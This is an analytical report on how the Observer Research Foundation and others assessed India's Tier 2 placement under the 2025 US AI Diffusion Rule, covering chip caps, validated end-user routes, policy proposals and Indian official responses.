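# The Observer Research Foundation on India's Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

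## What the January 2025 rule would have allowed India to import

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi that works mainly on foreign policy, economic policy and technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, sorted countries into three groups. It put India in the second, "Tier 2", which limited the computing power Indian companies could buy. Writers at ORF and its overseas affiliates then published on what this meant for India. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before exporters had to comply with it.

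### ORF and its funders

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) was founded in 1990, according to the MacArthur Foundation's page listing its grants to the institute. ORF has since added affiliates abroad, including ORF America in Washington and ORF Middle East in Dubai. ORF and India's Ministry of External Affairs jointly host the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual foreign policy conference in New Delhi. The ministry also pays for some of ORF's projects, with funding of about Rs 15.5 million in the year to March 2025.

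Reliance Industries gave the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) Rs 22.5 crore that year, a little over $2.6 million, out of about Rs 37 crore in declared domestic contributions. The conglomerate planned a large AI data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat, so ORF's biggest donor had a direct interest in how many chips India could import. ORF's list of trustees also names Jagannatha Kumar, chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, as honorary treasurer. The declarations list Reliance's gifts as core funding and general grants, with no project attached, and don't show whether the company influenced what ORF wrote about chips.

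Foreign donors gave about Rs 18.5 crore more in the same year, according to the Observer Research Foundation's separate list. The Gates Foundation gave the most. The US State Department gave about Rs 2.2 crore, and Google and Microsoft gave smaller sums. The rule would also have limited the Indian data centres of Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

### Purpose, country groups and dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, wrote the rule and explained its reasoning in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of specialised chips, so if the United States can influence where those clusters are located, it can influence who trains such models. Controls from 2022 and 2023 had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from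 China and a few other countries. The new rule applied to large quantities going everywhere else, partly because Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the earlier controls did not cover.

The rule also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, referred to making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

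The regulation required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, then relaxed the requirement by destination:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence once they had certified how they would use the chips.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, China and Russia among them. The existing near-ban stayed in place.
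- Tier 2 was everyone else, India included.

BIS gave two tests for Tier 1. The government had to have measures that stop advanced technology from leaking to third countries, and the country's firms had to work in an environment that would lead them to use AI in line with shared security interests. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, notes that Tier 2 included members of NATO and the European Union as well as Israel and Singapore. The firm's reading is that Washington believed none of these countries' governments had yet adopted controls on advanced chips like its own. If that is right, India's Tier 2 status reflected a judgement about its export controls more than about its friendliness to the United States.

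The Tier 1 exemption depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. It excluded any buyer that was headquartered outside Tier 1, or whose ultimate parent was, so an Indian company building a data centre in Japan could not have used it.

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, which was also its formal effective date, and published it in the Federal Register on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and some of the security requirements for data centres would have applied only from January 2026. Before either deadline, BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

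### Four ways for chips to reach India

The rule counted chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Officials usually converted TPP into "advanced GPUs", the kind of graphics processing units that train and run most AI models, and based their figures on Nvidia's H100.

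Small orders needed no licence. The regulatory text, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But the rule did not limit the number of buyers, and the White House confirmed that these orders would not count against national caps. Thirty unrelated Indian companies, each using its full allowance, could have imported about 51,000 H100-equivalents in one year. The exemption would have suited universities and hospitals, the fact sheet's examples, better than buyers who wanted a single large cluster.

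For larger orders, a company had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for India reached 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this cap at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027, and chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards it. It was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta.

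A government could raise its cap by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 GPUs, by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances is empty in AGORA's copy.

Under the third route, which was not subject to the cap, a company that met BIS's security standards could become a National Validated End User (NVEU), an approved data centre owner with its own allocation in one named country. The allocation limited the total computing power the company could have installed there. It started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose each quarter to 5,064 million, about 320,000 H100s, at the start of 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the schedule to keep these clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced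 models to need.

NVEU status came with heavy conditions. An Indian applicant would have had to:

- meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside assessor certifying compliance every year;
- show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies;
- give BIS a list of its customers, and an account of its chips twice a year;
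- show that it could prove the chips had not left India, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers;
- vet staff with unescorted access, and keep windows out of the server core.

It also could not train a model above the rule's control threshold in India without permission.

The rule was less clear about what the Indian government had to do. Under one passage, the US government "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves an NVEU. Under the guidelines attached to the rule, companies in Tier 2 countries are eligible if their government has an arrangement with the United States, and BIS may revoke the status if either government ends the arrangement. If the guidelines took precedence, an Indian company could have met every technical condition and still had to wait for a diplomatic agreement.

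The fourth route was for US cloud companies. A company based in a Tier 1 country could apply to become a Universal Validated End User (UVEU) and then build in many countries under one approval. It could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The number of chips a company could place in India therefore depended on its size. One that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, well above the entire country cap.

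Chips going to UVEUs and NVEUs did not count toward India's cap, according to the answers to common questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The 50,000 cap therefore applied only to buyers who wanted more than the small-order allowance and had no validated status. How much the limits would have held India back in practice was disputed.

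BIS had long run a general validated end-user programme, under which approved companies can receive many kinds of controlled goods without separate licences. The regulation lists only China and India as eligible destinations. The new data centre authorisations existed alongside this programme and had their own tests, and the paragraph that sets the Tier 2 cap makes no exception for countries eligible for the older programme. India's eligibility therefore did not give it a larger allocation of AI chips.

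### What the cap would have bought

Because the limits are in TPP, the number of chips they allow depends on the chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The cap then works out as

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips,

which is where the official 50,000 comes from. Nvidia's next generation does far more arithmetic per chip. The B200, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, comes to 36,000 TPP, and the same division gives about 21,900 chips.

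| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | B200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| NVEU, per company, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| NVEU, per company, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 140,700 |

An American chip executive made the same point at a meeting of officials, companies and researchers that Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, held on 10 April 2025. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report the executive as saying that for next-generation chips the controls would start to apply at roughly 17,000 GPUs instead of 50,000. They don't say which chip the executive meant. Dividing the cap by 17,000 gives about 46,500 TPP a chip. That is more than a B200 or the slightly faster version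 of it in Nvidia's GB200 systems (40,000 TPP, or 19,750 chips under the cap), but less than the chip in the later GB300 systems (60,000 TPP, or about 13,200). So the executive's number is plausible as a rough figure for a mix of the newest hardware, though it matches none of these chips exactly.

The 17,000 chips have the same total TPP as the 50,000 because each one does more, so the drop in number is not a two-thirds cut in what India could compute. But the rule used a chip's highest TPP across all the number formats it supports, and the GB300 gets its 60,000 from very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. At 8 bits it is about as fast as its predecessor, so a buyer who wanted it for 8-bit work would have used up the cap 50% faster than with the older chip, for no gain in speed.

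### Model weights and the open-weight exemption

Besides chips, the rule placed a new control on exports of model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would by default refuse for recipients based outside Tier 1. A Tier 1 company could still store its own weights in a secure facility in India and sell access to the model from there.

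The control also covered qualifying weights that non-American developers produced anywhere in the world on chips subject to US controls, which included nearly all advanced chips. An Indian developer that trained a closed model of that size on Nvidia hardware would have needed US permission to send the weights abroad. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce such a broad control outside the United States.

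Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this followed its general practice, and the security guidelines for data centres state that they do not prevent developers from deliberately publishing weights. A closed model was also exempt if its training had used less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks, so each stronger open release would have raised the threshold and exempted some closed models too.

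The rule did not stop Indian companies from downloading an open-weight model, adapting it and running it on whatever chips they had. It also added no restrictions on using closed models through an application or a programming interface. Participants at the Carnegie India meeting still wanted more certainty. Chaudhuri and Mohanty record a strong view among them that export controls should not apply to open-weight models. They also record a proposal that the Indian and US governments jointly declare their support for such models, to reassure developers in India who were building on them.

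## ORF's criticisms and proposals before the rescission, January to April 2025

When BIS announced the rule, researchers at ORF were hoping that the United States would give India access to more computing power. That month the institute published *India's AI Imperative* (2025), a collection of essays on Indian AI policy edited by Nandi, Chandola and Sarma. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to fund AI computing, models and skills, was aiming for 10,000 GPUs through partnerships with private companies, with a public subsidy of up to 50 percent. In the chapter on computing, Anulekha Nandi pointed out that Meta alone planned to have 600,000. Nandi wanted India to invest in public computing, set up a marketplace for private capacity and support Indian chip design, but the gap was wide enough that India would also need partners. One suggestion was for the United States to give Indian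 users time on supercomputers under the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a partnership the two governments had begun in 2022.

Neither Nandi's chapter nor the chapter on US-India relations by Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase mentions the AI Diffusion Rule. Nandi's most recent source dates from 5 December 2024, so the chapter was probably complete before the rule was announced. Nandi describes American chip controls as a way to curb China's AI ambitions and does not discuss whether they might also limit India.

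ORF published several commentaries on export controls over the next two months. Harsh Pant and Kalpit Mankikar's "Impending showdown in China-US techno-sphere" appeared two days after the announcement, and Erin Watson's "Chips, clouds, and checkpoints" appeared on 17 March. The commentary that dealt most directly with India's Tier 2 placement appeared on 4 March.

### Shekhar's case against the rule

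Raj Shekhar wrote the piece as a guest contributor. He was a fellow of the US-India AI Fellowship Program at ORF America and led responsible AI work at the National Association of Software and Services Companies (NASSCOM), the Indian technology industry's association. The rule would have limited chip purchases by companies in that industry. Shekhar signed the piece as an individual and did not claim to speak for NASSCOM or ORF.

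Shekhar considered the export controls that Washington introduced between October 2022 and December 2024, mainly against China, "understandable". Shekhar also found it plausible to extend them to countries that helped China, Russia or another embargoed country evade them, as long as Washington identified those countries from evidence rather than speculation. Shekhar objected to the January rule because Washington restricted about 150 countries without showing that they had helped with such evasion. The commentary attributes this to "an excess of fear and unchecked paranoia".

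Shekhar writes that Tier 2 countries hold nearly three-quarters of the world's people, but the share is about 60 percent. Tier 1 has about 1 billion people and the embargoed countries about 2 billion, which leaves around 5 billion of the world's 8 billion in Tier 2. That is still a very large group to restrict, so the correction does little to weaken the argument.

Some commentators had described the 150 countries as having weaker ties to the United States, stronger ties to its adversaries and more transactional foreign policies. Shekhar calls this too broad and gives India as the main counterexample, since it belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and had built a close strategic relationship with Washington. The point is stronger than Shekhar makes it, because Japan and Australia were both in Tier 1 and India was the only Quad member outside it.

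Other American decisions are hard to reconcile with India's Tier 2 placement. The White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) describes technology talks that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, held in New Delhi a week before the rule was announced. Sullivan announced there that Washington would soon remove regulations that had kept India's main nuclear organisations from working with American companies, according to The Wire's *US NSA Announces Easing of Export Controls on Indian Entities*. Meghna Pradhan (2025) notes that BIS's older validated end-user programme allowed approved Indian buyers to put controlled goods to limited military use, while Chinese buyers could use them only for specific civilian purposes.

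### The reasons for leaving India out of Tier 1

BIS published general tests for Tier 1 but did not explain the result for each country, so the reasons given for India's exclusion come mostly from outside analysts. Just after the announcement, Nayan Seth collected several in *Why did US exclude India from unrestricted access to AI chips?* for the broadcaster Voice of America. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University said that India's relationship with Russia "puts it outside a super safe category". Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentioned recent reports accusing a few Indian companies of aiding Russia's war on Ukraine. Jones also mentioned a perception that India controls and manages technology less robustly than some of the 18 Tier 1 partners.

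In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Barath Harithas cited India's "legacy of nonalignment", its Cold War policy of joining neither bloc. *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, published in The Diplomat in 2025, described the 18 Tier 1 countries as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China.

Political alignment can't be the whole explanation, though. Poland and the three Baltic states were also in Tier 2, although they are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy. Harithas largely agrees with Gibson Dunn that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement were like its own. This fits the White House's account of the 18 as places with "robust technology protection regimes", and it weakens Shekhar's argument from the Quad. India's membership is good evidence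 of shared interests in the Indo-Pacific, but not of how well Indian officials would track GPUs after they cleared customs.

Shekhar's demand for evidence of diversion is harder to answer. Winter-Levy (2025) makes the practical case against it in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. American officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips from cloud services abroad, or building data centres through shell companies in countries that could still import the chips. In 2023 they began to require licences for chip exports to several such countries, including the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 then got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. Officials considered the deal a success but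 thought the method too slow to repeat country by country.

Harithas describes the rule's aim as reducing the worldwide surplus of computing power so that less of it could reach China, because Washington could not police every data centre. By the time investigators can show that a country is a transit route for smuggling, the chips have usually gone, and the buyers can set up another shell company elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned in April that even short pauses in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

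All of this supports caution about a large group of countries, but much less of it is about India. Harithas lists countries in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe as flagged for diversion risk, and lists India separately, citing its nonalignment. Neither Harithas nor the analysts in Seth's article cite a case of AI chips reaching China through India.

Russia is a harder problem for Shekhar's argument. By the commentary's own test, Washington may restrict countries that help Russia get round controls, and the reports Jones mentioned are roughly that kind of evidence. The reports concerned a few companies, and Jones did not connect them with AI chips, so they would support penalties on those companies better than a cap on a whole country. Shekhar still needed to discuss them, because the commentary argues that controls must follow the evidence, but does not.

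### Chips in return for cooperation

In place of the rule, Shekhar wanted Washington to help countries such as India and Brazil build up their AI industries, and to ask for something in return. The commentary has a long list of possible terms:

- cooperation with American initiatives on AI safety and security, which could also reduce theft and diversion;
- agreements to share data across borders for American AI research;
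- duty-free entry for American AI products, and sites for American companies to do research or manufacturing;
- concessions outside AI, such as lower tariffs on US exports or less dependence on Chinese imports.

India's data might have been its strongest bargaining asset. Shekhar quotes a suggestion from the Indian press that the country use its "continental size datasets" to negotiate for GPUs.

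The rule already offered a bargain of this sort, doubling the cap for governments that signed an agreement and providing separate allocations for NVEUs. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists leverage for deals between countries as one of the rule's three priorities. Richard Rossow, another analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Seth that India would probably be on the short list for an allowance above the standard cap. Shekhar does not mention any of these routes.

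Under the rule, a country started with a cap and raised it by tightening its controls on technology. Shekhar's proposal starts instead with an offer of support, and many of the concessions it seeks in return are commercial. Those could have been worth more to American companies, but a lower tariff doesn't stop a buyer from reselling chips to China. Only the terms on safety and security address the problem that the rule was written for. India could also have lost a lot by cutting tariffs or handing over large datasets, and the commentary, which is addressed to Washington, doesn't weigh those losses.

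One of Shekhar's two closing warnings is that restricted countries would look for other partners and strengthen coalitions led by China. Evidence at the time suggested that China would struggle to supply these countries with AI hardware. According to Winter-Levy, US officials saw no sign that China could export AI chips in large numbers, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced chips. Harithas cites projections that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the end of 2025, while American labs and cloud companies would have 14.3 million accelerators in the United States alone, and these would be more powerful.

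The warning is more plausible over a longer period. Harithas expected Tier 2 countries to use up their American allocations first, then develop their own mid-range chips and build on Chinese open models. They could do that without formally allying with China.

Shekhar also warns that countries under economic pressure would set ethics and safety aside, and that international cooperation on AI governance would break down. The piece's title, "US's AI export controls at loggerheads with responsible governance", rests on this claim, which is the least supported of Shekhar's arguments. Shekhar gives no example of a government that had dropped a safety measure, or was considering it, because it could not buy enough chips.

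### Special Report 257: better terms within Tier 2

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered a month earlier. *U.S. AI Action Plan* (Yadav and Sarma, 2025) responded with recommendations on export controls and on the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on AI risks. ORF and ORF Middle East published it in April as Special Report 257. Siddharth Yadav was a technology fellow at ORF Middle East and Anirban Sarma directed ORF's Centre for Digital Societies, but they present the recommendations as their own.

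Yadav and Sarma credit the rule with setting clear standards for licences and would keep its three tiers, but they criticise the middle one. They argue that American leadership in AI depends on other countries joining American supply chains, and that companies in the middle tier have less reason to commit to those supply chains if they can never get the same treatment as companies in the top tier.

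Yadav and Sarma propose letting NVEUs and licence holders import more computing power if their country has adequate protections. They list cybersecurity, the physical security of data centres, the security of model weights, and supply chains that do not depend on embargoed countries. They also mention economic and military agreements with the United States as a ground for higher limits, but give no figures for those limits.

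For India, the effect would have depended on the size of the project. By 2027 an NVEU could have had about 140,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would have drawn roughly 300 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Reliance, ORF's largest donor, was planning a 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar, according to Harithas, and expected to use chips of that generation. A higher NVEU limit would have mattered a great deal to Reliance but hardly at all to a company planning a 50-megawatt data centre. Higher limits on ordinary licences would have helped more companies, because those without NVEU status shared the country cap.

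The rule also set a diplomatic condition, but its wording was unclear. Yadav and Sarma take the stricter reading, that the two governments had to sign an agreement before a company could apply for NVEU status. Harithas reports only that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to get an assurance from their government first.

Only companies based in Tier 1 could get Universal Validated End-User status. Yadav and Sarma proposed a conditional version for Tier 2, which would have required an intergovernmental agreement, compliance checks and regular security validation. They thought countries would be more willing to remove Chinese suppliers if they could get this status in return.

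An Indian cloud company could then have expanded into the Gulf, for example, without a separate authorisation there. The benefit within India is much less clear. If Washington had applied the existing UVEU limits, including the 7 percent ceiling for any one Tier 2 country, an Indian company with the new status would have had to put nearly all its chips outside India. The proposal would have needed different limits to help a company whose main market was India much, and Yadav and Sarma don't suggest any.

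Yadav and Sarma wanted to divide Tier 2 according to ties and agreements between governments, instead of applying one basic cap to every country in it. Their "favoured" countries include the members of I2U2, a grouping of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. India would have moved up within the tier, as would the Emirates, where ORF Middle East is based.

Harithas, whose paper they cite, had proposed a similar "Tier 2A" in February, with larger national allocations and faster NVEU approvals. Entry would have depended on how much AI infrastructure a country risked leaving stranded and on whether it agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. The enforcement condition is closer to what worried Washington. In 2023, US officials required licences for the Emirates because of the country's links with China, even though it had good relations with the United States.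 Grading countries by diplomatic ties would have helped India without resolving the doubts about its export controls, unless Washington also applied the security conditions from the first proposal.

Yadav and Sarma also suggest that a "case-by-case approach" to the middle tier may be beneficial. This is close to the system that had kept G42 waiting for months. India might have done well in individual negotiations because of its importance to Washington, but these would have brought back the delays that the rule was meant to end.

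Yadav and Sarma asked Washington not to tighten restrictions on middle-tier countries for researching Chinese open-weight models or adopting them selectively, provided that those countries' companies met the other NVEU requirements. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that was competitive with leading American ones. Officials in South Korea, Australia, Italy and Taiwan called for selective bans on Chinese models, and some in the United States wanted to ban DeepSeek's completely.

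The rule contained no such penalty, so the proposal would have protected Indian developers from a future restriction without giving them anything new. The same is true of Yadav and Sarma's request that Washington keep the exemption for open models developed in Tier 2 countries unchanged. They argue that narrowing it would let China present itself as the alternative supplier. Harithas had the same worry but doubted that the exemption would help much with the largest models. A Tier 2 developer would probably have to rent the computing power to train one and could not prove in advance that it would publish the weights, so a cautious cloud company might refuse the job.

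Yadav and Sarma's last proposal is an "International Democratic Compute Cluster" shared by the United States and key partners. They give it one sentence and don't specify where the machines would be, who would pay for them or how members would divide the computing time. It could have let Indian researchers use advanced chips without importing them, much like the supercomputer access that Nandi had wanted under iCET.

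### Where the two texts differ

Shekhar wanted the Trump administration to revisit restrictions on about 150 countries. Yadav and Sarma asked for exceptions and higher limits that would have gone mainly to governments with close ties to Washington. India would have gained either way, but many poorer countries would have gained only from Shekhar's approach, because Yadav and Sarma's graded tier would have left them on the basic cap.

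Shekhar, like Yadav and Sarma, appeals to American interests, but he also argues from fairness, citing unequal access to AI and United Nations resolutions on closing the gap. Yadav and Sarma don't make that argument in their case on export controls, which was probably sensible in a submission to an administration whose stated aim was American dominance. Their requests were also easier to grant, because BIS could have raised a limit or added a status by amending the rule, while Shekhar's bargain would have needed a new policy and a separate negotiation with each country.

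The proposals differ most on AI safety. Shekhar wanted Washington to lead a worldwide effort to harmonise safety standards and treated chips as a way to get other countries to join. Yadav and Sarma recommended that the US AI Safety Institute push for lighter regulation. Voluntary industry standards would replace legal requirements in some sectors, while areas such as national security and critical infrastructure would keep stricter rules.

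## The Indian government's response and the dispute over how much the caps mattered

Shekhar, Yadav and Sarma all addressed their proposals to Washington. Indian ministers hardly mentioned the rule in public between January and May 2025, and most accounts of the government's reaction come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### What officials said

Three days after BIS announced the rule, unnamed officials told the news agency Press Trust of India that the commerce and electronics ministries were among those looking into it. "We are evaluating the impact," they said, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). The next day, Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025) reported similar comments from a senior official.

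Another official told the Economic Times that the caps were "not an immediate crisis". Outlook Business repeated the remark in *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* and added that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had shared its concerns with the office of National Security Adviser Ajit Doval. Officials planned to raise the matter through iCET, which Doval led on the Indian side. On 20 January, Agarwal (2025) reported in *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon* that India would take its concerns to the incoming administration. Four days later, Das (2025) wrote in *Trump, Biden Moves Steer India's AI Policy* that policymakers were worried and MeitY was considering its options.

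The government could wait because exporters had until 15 May to comply. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), said this gave Donald Trump time to amend the rule. Chandak also told India Seatrade News that the industry had already made one representation to MeitY.

Ministers who spoke on the record mostly talked about India's own plans. At Davos in January, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said India was exploring developing its own GPU within three to five years, Storyboard18 reported. That would have been too late to help with a cap that ran to the end of 2027. On 7 February, Vaishnaw described the country's AI hardware to Parliament in detail without mentioning the American rule.

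A week later, parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked MeitY's most senior civil servant about the IndiaAI Mission's "challenges and constraints". The reply, as printed in the committee's *Demands for Grants (2025-26)* (2025), describes the mission's seven parts and its targets but mentions no constraints, so its omission of the chip caps doesn't prove much. The committee's own list of AI risks, which ranges from data privacy to data centres' electricity needs, also omits export controls.

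Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who ran the IndiaAI Mission, made the clearest on-the-record statement. He told the Financial Express that India was in talks with the United States about easing the curbs, according to telecomlive's *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*. The interview probably dates from before March 2025, because the newspaper mentioned an upcoming datasets platform, which the government launched that month.

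On 1 April a member of Parliament asked the commerce ministry about India's agreements on AI and chips. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in both the commerce and electronics ministries, cited an existing memorandum on semiconductor supply chains. He mentioned neither the rule nor the technology initiative that the two countries' leaders had announced in February (Ministry of Commerce & Industry, *Impact of US Tariffs*, 2025). Later that month, after US Vice President JD Vance visited India, unnamed insiders said the government was considering new negotiations on the cap, according to The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap*.

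India's foreign ministry does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule, and no part of the government appears to have formally protested it. The government may have complained in private.

The first direct question in Parliament came in July, two months after the rescission, when Asaduddin Owaisi, an opposition member, asked whether the government had approached Washington to have India reclassified or exempted. Prasada's reply is in MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), a Hindi text on the effect of the American restrictions. Prasada gave the dates on which the United States had issued and withdrawn the rule and described the IndiaAI Mission, but left out the talks that Singh had already mentioned to a newspaper.

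### The February joint statement and TRUST

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, met Trump at the White House on 13 February. In a joint statement they launched TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which in practice replaced iCET. They also promised to work with companies on a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". Chaudhuri and Mohanty summarise the roadmap's goals as speeding up the building of American-origin AI infrastructure in India, removing obstacles to financing, powering and connecting it, and supporting new AI models and applications.

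The first goal was awkward for Washington because its own rule at the time limited how much of that infrastructure India could have. Chaudhuri and Mohanty write that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hinder both the infrastructure building and the model development that TRUST was supposed to encourage.

The two governments could have reconciled some of this without abolishing the rule. They could have used the roadmap talks to negotiate the security agreement that could have doubled India's cap, but the 7 percent ceiling on American cloud companies would have remained.

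The participants in Carnegie India's April meeting, who included officials from both countries, wanted a larger change. They agreed that Washington had sound reasons for the rule, but recommended basing the caps on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler requirements, arguing that most of the relevant companies already had safeguards against smuggling. Population and use are reasonable measures of how many chips a country needs, but poor measures of how many might leak, which was BIS's worry. A company that smuggles chips is also unlikely to be among those with good safeguards.

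### India's plans compared with the caps

The IndiaAI Mission had a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore, or $1.2 billion, over five years. It planned to get most of its GPU capacity from private companies, which offered computing on their own machines at agreed prices. The government subsidised the researchers, start-ups and public bodies that used it.

Vaishnaw reported in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) that these companies had offered 18,693 GPUs by early February 2025, against the original target of 10,000. They had already installed 14,461 of them. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards the cap, so nearly all of the installed GPUs would have been outside it.

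That left 4,232 GPUs still to install. If all of them had been H100s that needed a licence, they would have used about 8 percent of the cap. Many would not have needed a licence, because the average for the ten companies that had qualified to bid was about 420 GPUs each, a quarter of what one company could import in a year under the small-order exemption.

The government was also slow to spend. It had budgeted Rs 551.75 crore for the mission in the year to March 2025 but had spent Rs 10 crore by the end of January, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The next year's allocation was Rs 2,000 crore. Even if MeitY had spent all of that on H100s at $25,000 each, it could have bought only about 9,000.

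The programme grew quickly after that. A second round of bids in the spring was expected to add about 15,000 GPUs, and Lokmat Times (2026) reported that the total had reached 38,231 by March 2026. At most 23,770 of these were new since February 2025. They would have used just under half the cap if they were all H100s, and slightly exceeded it if they were all Nvidia's newer B200s, of which the cap allowed only about 21,900. But the companies could have brought in many of them under the exemption.

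Private demand could have been much larger. Outlook Business reported that Reliance and Nvidia were planning a 1-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar, while other accounts put the campus at 3 gigawatts. In January 2025, Hsiao reported in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties* that Reliance intended to use Nvidia's GB200 systems and finish within 24 months.

A GB200 chip with its share of servers and cooling needs roughly 2.1 kilowatts, so the smaller, one-gigawatt version of Reliance's project would run about 470,000 of them. The country cap would have covered 19,750 chips, which would use about 42 megawatts. Reliance could have used up India's entire licensed allowance until 2028 by building the first 4 percent of that version.

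| Source of demand | H100-equivalents | Compared with the 50,000 cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IndiaAI Mission, original target | 10,000 | 20% |
| IndiaAI GPUs offered but not installed, February 2025 | 4,232 | 8% |
| IndiaAI second round, spring 2025 | 15,000 | 30% |
| Jamnagar at 1 gigawatt | about 1.2 million | 24 times |
| Jamnagar at 3 gigawatts | about 3.6 million | 71 times |

The table treats each IndiaAI GPU as an H100 and assumes that Reliance would have filled all of Jamnagar's capacity with GB200s. The Jamnagar rows therefore show the most the company could have wanted, and they count a gigawatt of capacity that was only planned.

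### The case that India had enough routes

Sahu and Rao (2025) argued in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, written for the Bengaluru think tank the Takshashila Institution, that India could get more, mainly because the 50,000 figure applied to only one route. A company with NVEU status could have had the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which they called the world's largest public AI cluster. By comparison, the IndiaAI Mission was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide.

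They thought smaller data centre operators taking this route might struggle to meet the American security standard, and that removing Chinese suppliers could cause trouble elsewhere in a company's business. They also thought it implausible that the US government would approve any Indian NVEU without assurances from the Indian government. They advised negotiating these assurances through iCET and the Quad, so their case that India would have enough chips depended on diplomacy that had not yet happened.

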